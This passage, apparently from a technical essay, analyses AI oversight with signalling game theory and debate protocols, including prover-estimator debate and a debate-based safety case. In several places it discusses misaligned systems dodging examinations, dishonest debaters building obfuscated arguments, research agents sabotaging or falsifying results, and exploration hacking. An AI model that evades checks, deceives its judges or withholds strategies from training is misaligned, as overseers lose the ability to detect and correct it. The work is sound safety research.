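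Sequential equilibrium allows this odd belief, just as it allowed Sam to suspect Ruth of fabricating. If aligned systems are nine times as common as misaligned ones, but misaligned systems accept by mistake ten times as often, then the odds are 10 to 9 that a system that accepts is misaligned.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps proposed several restrictions on such beliefs, of which the intuitive criterion is the most widely used. It applies to a move that neither type makes in equilibrium. For each type, we compare the equilibrium payoff with the most the type could earn from the move if the receiver gave a best reply to some belief. If one type would lose even then and the other might gain, the receiver should be certain that the move came from the type that might gain. The equilibrium fails the criterion if that type would then want to make the move.

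In the equilibrium where both types skip, a misaligned system gets 3 and could get at most 2 by accepting. An aligned system gets 2 and could get 3 by accepting. The judge should therefore conclude that a system that accepts is aligned, and trust it. Aligned systems would then accept, so this equilibrium fails. The equilibrium where both types accept passes the same test, because only a misaligned system could gain by skipping, so the judge is right to restrict a system that skips.

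*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses a well-known difficulty with the criterion, the Stiglitz critique. If the judge changes how to interpret an unexpected move, the meaning of the expected move changes too. Once aligned systems accept, skipping suggests misalignment, so a misaligned system can no longer count on the payoff of 3 that the argument for excluding it relied on. This is not a problem in the oversight game. Misaligned systems would accept too, but the judge would still trust a system that accepts because nine in ten are aligned.

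The critique is stronger in Michael Spence's model of the job market, where workers use education to show their ability. There the criterion rejects pooling even when almost no workers have low ability, so high-ability workers must still get costly education to distinguish themselves from those few.

### The same result from an added strategy

Under the criterion, the judge considers who had a reason to make a surprising move. In their 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson reach the same conclusion without relying on this reasoning. They treat the two types as separate players and give the weak type, here the misaligned system, one more strategy.

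The new strategy is a coin toss between accepting and skipping. It gives the misaligned system a payoff slightly lower, by ε, than tossing its own coin would, so the system never has a reason to use it. For the judge, the toss has the same consequences as if both types had independently chosen at random. If the toss leads to acceptance, the judge's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 for trusting and 0.1 for restricting. These payoffs match a situation that could already arise in the original game, so the new strategy is strongly irrelevant in the sense explained earlier.

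Now redraw the tree without changing the payoff table. The misaligned system first decides whether to skip. If it doesn't, it chooses between the coin toss and accepting outright. Suppose the predicted outcome is that both types skip, and let *t* be the probability that the judge would trust a system that accepts. Accepting outright earns the misaligned system 2*t*. The toss earns

½ · 3 + ½ · 2*t* − ε = 1.5 + *t* − ε,

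which is more than 2*t* for every possible *t* when ε is small. By backward induction, a misaligned system that mistakenly fails to skip will toss the coin. Outright acceptance would take another mistake, so it is negligible by comparison.

Almost every unexpected acceptance then results from the toss or from an aligned system's mistake. In either case, the judge does better to trust the system. So the judge trusts a system that accepts, and aligned systems gain by accepting. The prediction that both skip therefore fails. Since the added strategy was irrelevant, an invariant theory must also rule out that prediction in the original game.

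The misaligned system's decision to use the coin toss also randomises the behaviour attributed to the aligned one. A sceptic might object to this, but Govindan and Wilson can allow it because neither type's choice affects the other's payoff. They say the device doesn't work in every game tree, and give a second derivation that uses outside players like Ann and Bob. In the oversight game, under Bob's belief, the odds that a system that accepts is aligned would be at least 18 to 1.

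Another way to avoid the device is to treat the sender as one player who plans for both types before learning which it is. *On Forward Induction* (Govindan and Wilson, 2009) proves that, for two players and generic payoffs, an outcome satisfies forward induction if every tree with the same reduced payoff table has a sequential equilibrium with that outcome. An ordinary duplicate is enough to show this in the oversight game. Always skipping earns the sender 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 3 = 2.1 on average. In the new tree, the sender first decides whether to always skip and, if not, chooses among the other plans or tosses a weighted coin. If the sender tosses the coin, it always skips with probability 0.9 and otherwise has only the aligned type accept. In the equilibrium where both types skip, *t* is at most one half, so the sender earns at least 2.01 by tossing the coin and at most 1.9 from any plan in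 which the misaligned type accepts. A judge who sees an acceptance should therefore attribute it to the aligned type.

This version uses only duplicates, but nobody in the oversight story makes such a plan. Training produces either an aligned or a misaligned system, which then acts for itself. The version with separate players fits the story better but needs the less familiar definition of irrelevance. Even so, this is the best case so far for using invariance to constrain a prediction. The belief that supports mutual skipping looks unreasonable in its own right, and two derivations that don't appeal directly to the sender's reasons both rule it out.

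### When the conclusion matters for oversight

In the game as described, the judge trusts every system and is wrong about one in ten, whether both types accept the examination or both skip it. Which equilibrium occurs matters for safety only if the examination can reveal something.

Suppose the examination catches 80% of misaligned systems and never fails an aligned one. A misaligned system that takes it then gets at most 0.4 on average, so it prefers to skip, which gives it 1 even if the judge restricts it. There is now an equilibrium in which aligned systems take the examination, misaligned ones skip and the judge is always right. But there is also still a sequential equilibrium in which both types skip and the judge trusts every misaligned system. It survives because the judge can distrust even a system that passes, provided misaligned systems are at least 45 times as likely as aligned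 ones to take the examination by mistake. The intuitive criterion rules out this second equilibrium.

The result also depends on what the judge knows about the payoffs. Return to the examination without results, and suppose that a misaligned system gains an extra *b* by taking it, perhaps because it learns how developers test for misalignment:

- If *b* is below 1, accepting can't improve on the 3 that the system gets by skipping, and the intuitive criterion applies as before.
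- If *b* is between 1 and 2, a misaligned system might gain by accepting, so the criterion no longer excludes it. Govindan and Wilson's derivation still works, because the coin toss remains better than outright acceptance.
- If *b* is between 2 and 3, a misaligned system is tempted to accept at a lower chance of trust than an aligned one needs. The judge has good reason to be suspicious, and mutual skipping is stable.

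An invariant theory gives the right answer in each case, but only if the judge knows *b*. In practice, the judge is unlikely to know how much a misaligned system values information about its tests.

Debate raises a further difficulty because making an argument may not itself affect a debater's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, separates signalling games, where the sender's action itself affects payoffs, from cheap talk, where it doesn't. If making any given argument has the same direct effect on an aligned and a misaligned debater's payoffs, and both want the judge's trust, no unused argument can benefit only one of them, so the intuitive criterion excludes nothing. For forward induction to help a judge, the same move must affect honest and dishonest debaters' payoffs differently, for instance because an offer to answer follow-up questions is riskier for a liar.

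### Experiments with people

In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) tested whether people play the more refined of two equilibria. They ran 13 sessions with students from three universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, six participants formed three random, anonymous pairs. The sender in each pair learned which of two equally likely types they were and chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. Most games lasted ten periods.

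One of the games closely resembles the oversight game. In its unintuitive equilibrium, one type gets 3 and could get at most 2 by sending the unexpected message. The other type gets 2 and could get 3 by sending it. The intuitive equilibrium made up 53% of outcomes in the first five periods and 68% in the next five. The unintuitive equilibrium's share fell from 13% to 3%, and the remaining outcomes were not equilibria. In a longer run of the same game, every outcome after the tenth period was the intuitive equilibrium.

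Other games in the study gave weaker results. In one, the share of outcomes matching the stable equilibrium fell from 30% to 20%, while the share matching a less refined equilibrium rose from 35% to 43%. Banks and colleagues concluded that no refinement predicted well in every game. Senders also tended to choose the message that was better for their own type, even where theory predicted that both types would send the same one. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness also describe earlier experimental results on forward induction as mixed.

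Some of this variation comes from how people learn. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria and found that play adjusted differently, which could make the less refined equilibrium more common. For example, suppose that in the oversight game an aligned system gets 2 for skipping and a misaligned one gets 2 for accepting, whatever the judge does. Either type gets 3 for the opposite choice if the judge trusts it and 0 if not. The same two pooling outcomes exist, and the intuitive criterion still rejects mutual skipping.

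But if the judge at first replies at random, the certain 2 is better than an average of 1.5, so aligned systems skip and misaligned ones accept. The judge learns to distrust acceptance and trust skipping. Misaligned systems then switch to skipping, which now earns them 3, and play settles on the outcome the criterion rejects. The judge's suspicion of acceptance is no longer odd, since every system that accepted was misaligned. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* reports that Brandts and Holt's account of belief formation captures the direction in which players switch strategies but not the speed.

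The least favourable evidence comes from Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*. Their 228 participants played firms and investors. A firm knew whether its market was big or small and chose how many stores to open, and an investor then valued the firm. In one scenario, if all firms opened five stores and the investor gave them an average valuation, big-market firms earned $0.84 and small-market firms $0.63. If big-market firms instead opened seven stores to prove their type and small-market firms opened four, they earned $0.67 and $0.52. The intuitive criterion rejects the five-store equilibrium because only a big-market firm could benefit from opening six, even though both types earn more at five stores than when big-market firms prove their type.

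Across 1,368 choices, only 20.9% matched the intuitive criterion, fewer than the 33.3% expected from random choice. By contrast, 63.5% matched the undefeated refinement, a rival rule that discards an equilibrium if another is better for every type of sender. Participants who said they understood the game well were less likely to follow the intuitive criterion, so confusion does not easily explain the result. Strategic stability implies the criterion, so most of these choices also went against the prediction that Govindan and Wilson's axioms support. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* describes similar failures where another equilibrium was better for the players.

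These results don't carry over directly to the oversight game, where aligned systems prefer one equilibrium and misaligned systems prefer the other, so the undefeated refinement keeps both. But a costly test that aligned systems could pass, and that every type would rather avoid, would be much more like the store game, where people mostly skipped the costly proof.

### Experiments with language models

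Language models can act as receivers, though they do not always draw the conclusions that theory requires. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models sent each other numbers while playing games. In repeated games, receivers' actions depended on messages from models instructed to signal in 29 of 69 tests. With random numbers, this happened in 3 of 61 tests, about what chance alone would produce. The receivers were responding to structure in the messages, but they could not have been inferring a hidden type, because no player had one.

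Hidden information makes the task harder. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the internal representations of three open-weight models in games including a form of poker and a secret-word game. As play went on, the models' beliefs about hidden cards and opponents' types drifted away from Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also notes that language models do not perfectly match the rational receivers of persuasion theory, so its experiments varied the receiving model.

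Performance depends heavily on the model. *Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five language models on 62 persuasion settings with clear theoretical answers. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched the theory closely enough to be used in the main experiments. Both are reasoning models, and stronger ones have appeared since. A good test would disguise the game, because a strong model may recognise Beer–Quiche from textbooks. The test could also offer the inferior coin toss to only some senders, to see whether this changes the judge's response to acceptance.

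### A trained judge and moves it never saw

A judge that learns only from experience may have no settled belief about an accepted examination. If every system skips the examination during training, no reward depends on how the judge would treat a system that accepts. The judge's response to acceptance then comes from earlier training or from what it has learned about other moves. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models language models as approximate Bayesian learners and assumes that their predictions never rule out anything that can happen in play. That assumption does not determine what they should believe about a move that no system makes.

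Occasional random choices would help. If each type accepts the examination at random 1% of the time, nine in ten of the systems that accept are aligned, and a judge that learns from these cases will trust them. Mutual skipping then breaks down without invariance or forward induction. But random acceptances have to be about equally common in both types, or at least not nine times as common among misaligned systems. Developers who train misaligned models to provide examples for the judge could easily break this condition, because such models may take the examination for reasons that a naturally misaligned system would not have.

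Theories of learning reach similar conclusions under specific assumptions. Fudenberg and He (2017) use repeated play to derive restrictions even tighter than the intuitive criterion, but they assume that players already know one another's payoffs at the start. In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa found that play inconsistent with Nash equilibrium was more common when participants kept the same type throughout and so never learned how the other type fared. An AI system that stays aligned or misaligned throughout likewise never learns how the other type fares.

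Developers can shape how the judge responds when a system accepts an examination. They can include accepted examinations in the judge's training data, even if no system would choose to take one, or instruct the judge to trust any system that accepts and passes. If aligned systems know about this rule and expect the judge to follow it, they have a reason to accept. The judge then doesn't have to work out why a system would make a surprising move, but the developers still have to be right about which type of system gains more from the examination.

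## Prover-estimator debate

In the original debate game, a debater wins by showing the judge what is wrong with the other side's argument. This fails if the argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for such cases. One debater, the prover, still defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than refute it. The judge is again a fixed rule, so it doesn't draw conclusions about the debaters' motives.

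### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew where the error was. To build one, the debater repeatedly picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, that would support the answer if true, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending a true claim or relying on several false ones that nobody can identify.

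As a simplified example, suppose the question is whether the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one, it could factor the number. The honest debater can offer a proof that the test works, but the dishonest one can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong too. Whichever step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

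Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest ones contained 20 to 30 claims when less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only if an argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

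### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out the whole argument. The opponent then points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take.

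Another version allows for uncertain judgements. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and estimates a three-quarters chance that people would find a flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes this, human raters assess the study, and the model wins if about three quarters of them find the flaw. The number of judgements this version needs grows with the square of a measure of how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer.

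The honest debater's method works against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. New dishonest arguments therefore don't change the outcome, apart from chance errors, as long as the judge can still assess the disputed step.

But this result covers only problems whose full argument is short enough to write out in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. For a large program, the debater would need to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, the debaters instead split a claim into sub-claims and follow only one at each level. This takes much less work, but it allows obfuscated arguments again.

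### How the debate proceeds

Prover-estimator debate is recursive. It deals with a yes-or-no question in these steps:

1. The prover answers yes or no.
2. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover declares the estimate too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
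4. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
5. Another random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out what it implies for the main claim. The prover gains if this differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. The prover chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the new main claim, and the debaters return to step 3.
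7. When the debate reaches its last level, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the rules compare this verdict with the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Let *p* be the estimator's probability for the current claim. Let *m* be 1 if the draw or the human verdict supports the claim and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1, −1 or 0 if the prover called the estimate too low, too high or about right. With *k* levels still to go, the prover's reward is

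*a*(*m* − *p*)/ρᵏ.

The designers choose a number ρ greater than 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With *d* levels, the initial reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is smaller than the stake in any later round.

Suppose the question is whether most of five drug trials show a benefit, and four do. A person can check a single trial, so *d* is 1. If ρ is 2, the initial reward is 1/4, the next round has a stake of 1/2, and the human verdict has a stake of 1. If both sides are honest, the prover earns 1/4 at the start and nothing afterwards.

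If the estimator lies and gives "yes" a probability of zero, the prover gets no initial reward and calls the estimate too low. If the estimator then gives the true probabilities for the trials, they imply that the answer is yes, which contradicts its first estimate, and the prover earns 1/2. To stay consistent, the estimator could suggest that two of the four favourable trials, chosen at random, don't show a benefit. The prover earns nothing in that round, but each favourable trial now has a probability of only 1/2. The prover picks one and calls its estimate too low. A person confirms that the trial shows a benefit, and the prover earns 1/2. Either way, the estimator loses twice as much by lying as it would by being honest.

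The rules also remove the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number is prime and splits the possible factors into eight ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but neither side can tell which. In older recursive debates, the opponent had to pick the right range. Here the estimator can give each claim of "no factor in this range" a probability of 7/8. If the prover picks one of these claims and calls the estimate too low, it gains 1/8 with probability 7/8 and loses 7/8 with probability 1/8, for an average of zero. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. The estimator can run the quick primality test and give "prime" a probability of zero at the start, so the false answer earns the prover nothing there.

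### Stable decompositions

The honest prover can be sure of its reward only if its argument isn't too sensitive to errors in any part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's distribution gets each sub-claim wrong with probability at most ε, what it implies for the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and at every claim the debate might reach.

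The drug example is 2-stable. If the estimator gets each trial wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of errors among the four favourable trials is at most 4ε. Overturning the majority takes at least two such errors, so the probability of overturning it is at most 2ε.

Suppose instead that the answer is yes only if all five trials show a benefit, and they all do. The estimator can deny the main claim and suggest that one trial, chosen at random, shows no benefit. It then gives each trial a 4/5 probability of showing a benefit, so the prover earns only 1/5 when a person checks one. That is less than the 1/4 it would get from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying. Setting ρ to 5 would fix this, but in a debate with ten levels it would also shrink the initial reward from about one part in 2,000 of the final stake to one in 49 million.

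Decomposition stability measures how much a conclusion depends on its premises, whether or not anyone is playing a game. It is unrelated to Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets, which concern errors in the players' strategies. A debate can have a stable decomposition and an equilibrium outside every stable set, or the reverse.

The proof uses decomposition stability only to show that an honest prover can earn enough. An estimator can resist a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable. If a question has no stable argument, the protocol may therefore fail to reward a correct answer, but it still doesn't reward a false one. The exception is when the designers create stability by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence. Safety then requires the evidence to be independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

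*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol to a wider audience. In the comments, Barnes objected that it did not solve the original examples of obfuscation, where the problem was to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. A protocol can avoid being fooled simply by accepting neither. Barnes also thought the stability condition was strong, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has yet measured.

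### The guarantee

The theorem shows that if the prover can answer every sub-claim and has a stable decomposition, a single honest strategy earns it at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against every estimator, however powerful, on all but a small share of questions. The estimator may need a different reply to each prover strategy, but it always has one that limits the prover's average payoff to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the prover's share of correct answers.

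To construct this reply in their proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. They look for a test, built from the prover's behaviour, that can distinguish these estimates from the truth. If they find one, they adjust the estimates slightly to make the test less successful. They repeat this until no test succeeds by more than a small margin. The process needs few enough adjustments that the finished estimator is not much larger than the prover. But the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, because each adjustment requires the true answers and so nobody could carry out the process in practice.

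The result gives a good estimator for each fixed prover strategy, but that estimator relies on consulting the strategy. In a zero-sum game, von Neumann's minimax theorem would guarantee a single randomised estimator that does well against all prover strategies if there were a good reply to every random mixture of them. The result doesn't cover these mixtures, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

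The two promises together limit the number of wrong answers at equilibrium. Let *h* be the honest payoff 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and suppose the prover answers a share *γ* of questions wrongly. The estimator can then hold it to (1 − *γ*)*h* + *η*, where *η* is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator grows. By switching to the honest strategy, the prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)*h*, where ε covers questions on which the assumptions fail. If neither side can gain more than *α* by switching, then

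*γ* ≤ 2ε + (*η* + 2*α*)/*h*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *η* to ε*h* and require *α* to be smaller than ε*h*, so the prover gives wrong answers to less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. They state this result for approximate Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits first. The argument requires only that neither side can gain much by switching strategies, so it also applies to approximate Nash equilibria, provided the prover uses one fixed policy instead of randomising among several.

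This guarantee is about the average over all questions, so the errors could be concentrated in one subject. Li and colleagues designed their 2026 protocol partly to give a guarantee for each question.

### New strategies and irrelevant sub-claims

The guarantee still holds if the estimator gains a new strategy within the rules. The honest prover's strategy already works against estimators of any size, and the estimator keeps all its old replies, so both parts of the inequality above still hold. An action outside the rules, such as influencing the person who gives the final verdict, could break the guarantee.

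A new strategy for the prover is more dangerous. The prover can still earn the honest payoff, but the estimator can reply to the new strategy only if it can use the same new ability. If the prover discovers a fast way to factor numbers and the estimator doesn't, the estimator can no longer protect itself by giving every range of factors the same probability. Irving made this assumption explicit in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, saying the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", and expected this to fail if the prover were a stronger or very different model.

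The prover's yes-or-no answer affects only the initial reward. If the estimator gives the truth a probability *t*, a correct answer earns *th* on average and a wrong one earns (1 − *t*)*h*. So *t* plays the same role as the judge's preference for the right answer in the original debate game. If a new ability lets the prover settle questions on which the estimator can only guess, *t* is one half and the two answers are duplicates. The prover can still gain reward later by exposing the estimator's mistakes, whichever answer it gave. No invariant theory could then predict honesty, and the cause would be the unequal abilities rather than a flaw in the theory.

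Adding a strategy that only duplicates an existing one or does worse cannot change the value of the game, but adding irrelevant sub-claims raises the theorem's limit on the estimator's size. This limit is proportional to *q* times 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims. Suppose the prover has five sub-claims and adds five more that make no difference to the main claim. The decomposition is exactly as stable as before, because errors in the added statements can't affect the conclusion, but the limit is 65,536 times larger. An estimator that recognises the padding may manage with a much smaller size, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

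The prover may also choose one of the irrelevant statements for the next round. If it knows that an obscure statement is true and the estimator can only estimate its probability as one half, the prover gains half the stake by calling the estimate too low. The prover therefore has a reason to use the statement even though it is irrelevant to the question, so using it fails the test for an irrelevant strategy. The prover loses this advantage if both sides know equally little about the added statements or if the estimator can consult what the prover knows.

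Repeating evidence causes a different problem. Suppose only two of five drug trials show a benefit, so the correct answer is no. If the prover lists one of those two trials three times and the rule counts entries, four of the seven entries support the drug. The estimator can't object to any entry, because each one is true. Duplicating a sub-claim is therefore different from duplicating a strategy. For this reason, voting requires independent evidence, and someone has to check for independence before the debate begins.

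### How the safety case uses equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses prover-estimator debate as its main example. The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by falsifying results. The developer must show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the system makes few errors in every such equilibrium, that continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment, and that the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

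The argument that equilibria contain few errors relies on an imaginary procedure that would expand every branch of every argument and ask a human judge about each one. Debate is supposed to produce nearly the same answers with much less work. The developer has to show that the procedure's answers are usually true and remain true under slight disturbances. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner raised the concern that if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, the prover can steer the debate towards it. Irving replied that such bias can make even the full procedure unsafe, so the safety argument could fail regardless of the debate rules.

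If the error claim holds, all approximate equilibria contain few errors, including any that a refinement keeps, whether or not the refinement is invariant. The developer therefore doesn't need to choose among subgame perfection, stable sets and other theories. If some equilibria did contain many errors, a refinement that excluded them would help only if training also avoided them, and the axioms of rational choice don't establish that it would.

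The word "approximate" matters more. In a debate with ten levels and ρ equal to 2, the honest payoff is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. If the estimator is honest and the prover answers every question wrong but otherwise plays perfectly, the prover could gain only that much by switching to correct answers, and the estimator could gain nothing by lying. If the developer treats any possible gain below 0.001 as negligible, this counts as an approximate equilibrium, even though every answer is wrong. In an exact equilibrium with a fixed prover policy, the theorem would allow at most 3% wrong answers if ε is 1%. To guarantee fewer than 5% wrong answers in an approximate equilibrium, *α* would have to be below about 0.000005. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant wouldn't help, because the random variation in rewards would grow by the same factor.

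A stable decomposition reduces this problem but does not remove it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with *q*ᵈ in simple recursive debate. With ten levels, five sub-claims each and ρ of about 2, that is about a thousand debates instead of ten million.

It is also hard to verify that a model could gain little by changing its strategy. The model might avoid trying certain profitable strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. One test in the safety case sketch is to hold the prover fixed and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the estimator had not been holding back good replies. But the sketch offers no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking and describes this as a major gap.

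### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained language models on a version of the protocol using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Larger runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

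The estimator earned rewards for accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. The prover earned rewards for finding the estimator's mistakes and for decompositions that led to correct answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Training updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth iteration, roughly following Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to let the estimator adapt before changing the prover. The main run had at most 100 iterations, so the prover received no more than about 20 updates.

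Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In the larger runs, the prover's reward stayed near zero and the estimator's score remained erratic. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half at every level.

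Guan and Hou describe such results as a collapse into uninformative equilibria, but they did not test whether either model could gain by changing strategy. The prover had also barely changed, so the results are better evidence of stalled training than of an equilibrium. Saying "one half" to everything can be a reasonable reply to a prover that knows no more than the estimator, but against a prover that knows the answers, the estimator would lose half the stake when a person gives the final verdict. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer every sub-claim, so results from two models that are both guessing don't contradict it.

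Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, not merely to scale. Their experiment shows that adding these incentives to a standard training method is not enough to make small models follow them. This matters for the safety case, which needs separate evidence that training reaches equilibrium. But the experiment can't show that the protocol itself is at fault, because the models were small, the judge's labels were noisy, and nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent sub-claims. Rewarding the estimator for accuracy also changed the game, because its gains no longer equalled the prover's losses. The debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the protocol's defence against obfuscation.

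Guan and Hou propose checking the judge's labels first, then training the estimator on a fixed set of coherent claims, then letting both models learn together, and only then testing obfuscated arguments. If a run used the protocol's own rewards, developers could also detect when the prover can't support its answers with stable arguments it understands, even without knowing the correct answers. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such a prover's average payoff will stay below a known threshold.

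## Debate with a limit on sensitivity

The guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best reply depends on what the prover does. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of problems without either weakness. The second debater has a much simpler job, which is to measure how much a conclusion depends on each piece of evidence and then pick one piece to examine.

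### How the debate proceeds

Suppose an AI system, Alice, has written a social science paper that relies on a certain statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. A second system, Bob, looks for flaws. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the main claim.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims, here one for each paper, and answers each of them. An agreed rule, here a majority vote, must turn these answers into the answer she has already given. If it doesn't, she loses.
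3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above a limit ρ, fixed in advance, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. It becomes the new main claim, and they return to step 2.
5. After *d* rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it, and Bob wins if not.

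Bob never has to work out which of Alice's answers is false, as he did in the 2018 argument about PSPACE.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would change the conclusion. If she says that 66 papers support the assumption, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because without them only 49 remain. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many such blocks fit into the argument when they may overlap in part. It is the solution of a linear program, which maximises or minimises a sum subject to linear constraints:

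maximise Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*,

where no weight *w*(*B*) is negative and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

minimise Σ *t*ᵢ over all sub-claims *i*,

where no *t*ᵢ is negative and the weights inside each sensitive block add up to at least 1. Bob solves this version and picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ divided by the total. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting: one packs in as many blocks as possible, and the other spreads the least weight that still hits every block. Both come from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. According to *Rational degree is polynomially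 related to degree* (2026), the dual quantity goes back to work by Scott Aaronson on how many queries it takes to check a proof at random.

If Alice claims that 66 papers are in favour, Bob can give each of them a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The first program reaches the same value if we spread weight evenly over all groups of 17 until each paper carries a total of 1, so this value is optimal for both programs. If Alice claims only 50 papers in favour, a single error overturns the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

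Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this sensitivity equals the stability in prover-estimator debate. In the earlier example with four favourable drug trials out of five, any two of the four form a sensitive block, so the sensitivity is 4/2 = 2, which matches the 2-stability found there. The proof appears in a July 2026 revision that also corrected an error in their main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the separate probability of error in each sub-claim. Chen, Li and Xun, who helped develop the new protocol, found and fixed the mistake.

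### The chance of catching a lie

If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice claims that 66 papers in the vote are in favour, his chance is at least 17/66, or 26%. If she claims 50, it could be as low as 2%.

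A false sub-claim then becomes the main claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After *d* rounds, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. The debaters therefore repeat the debate, and Alice must win every time. Running it 293 times catches a false answer with 99% probability, whereas checking every branch of a three-level tree with 99 sub-claims per claim would take 970,299 judgements. For the chance of missing a lie to shrink as questions get longer, the number of runs must grow as ρᵈ log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question.

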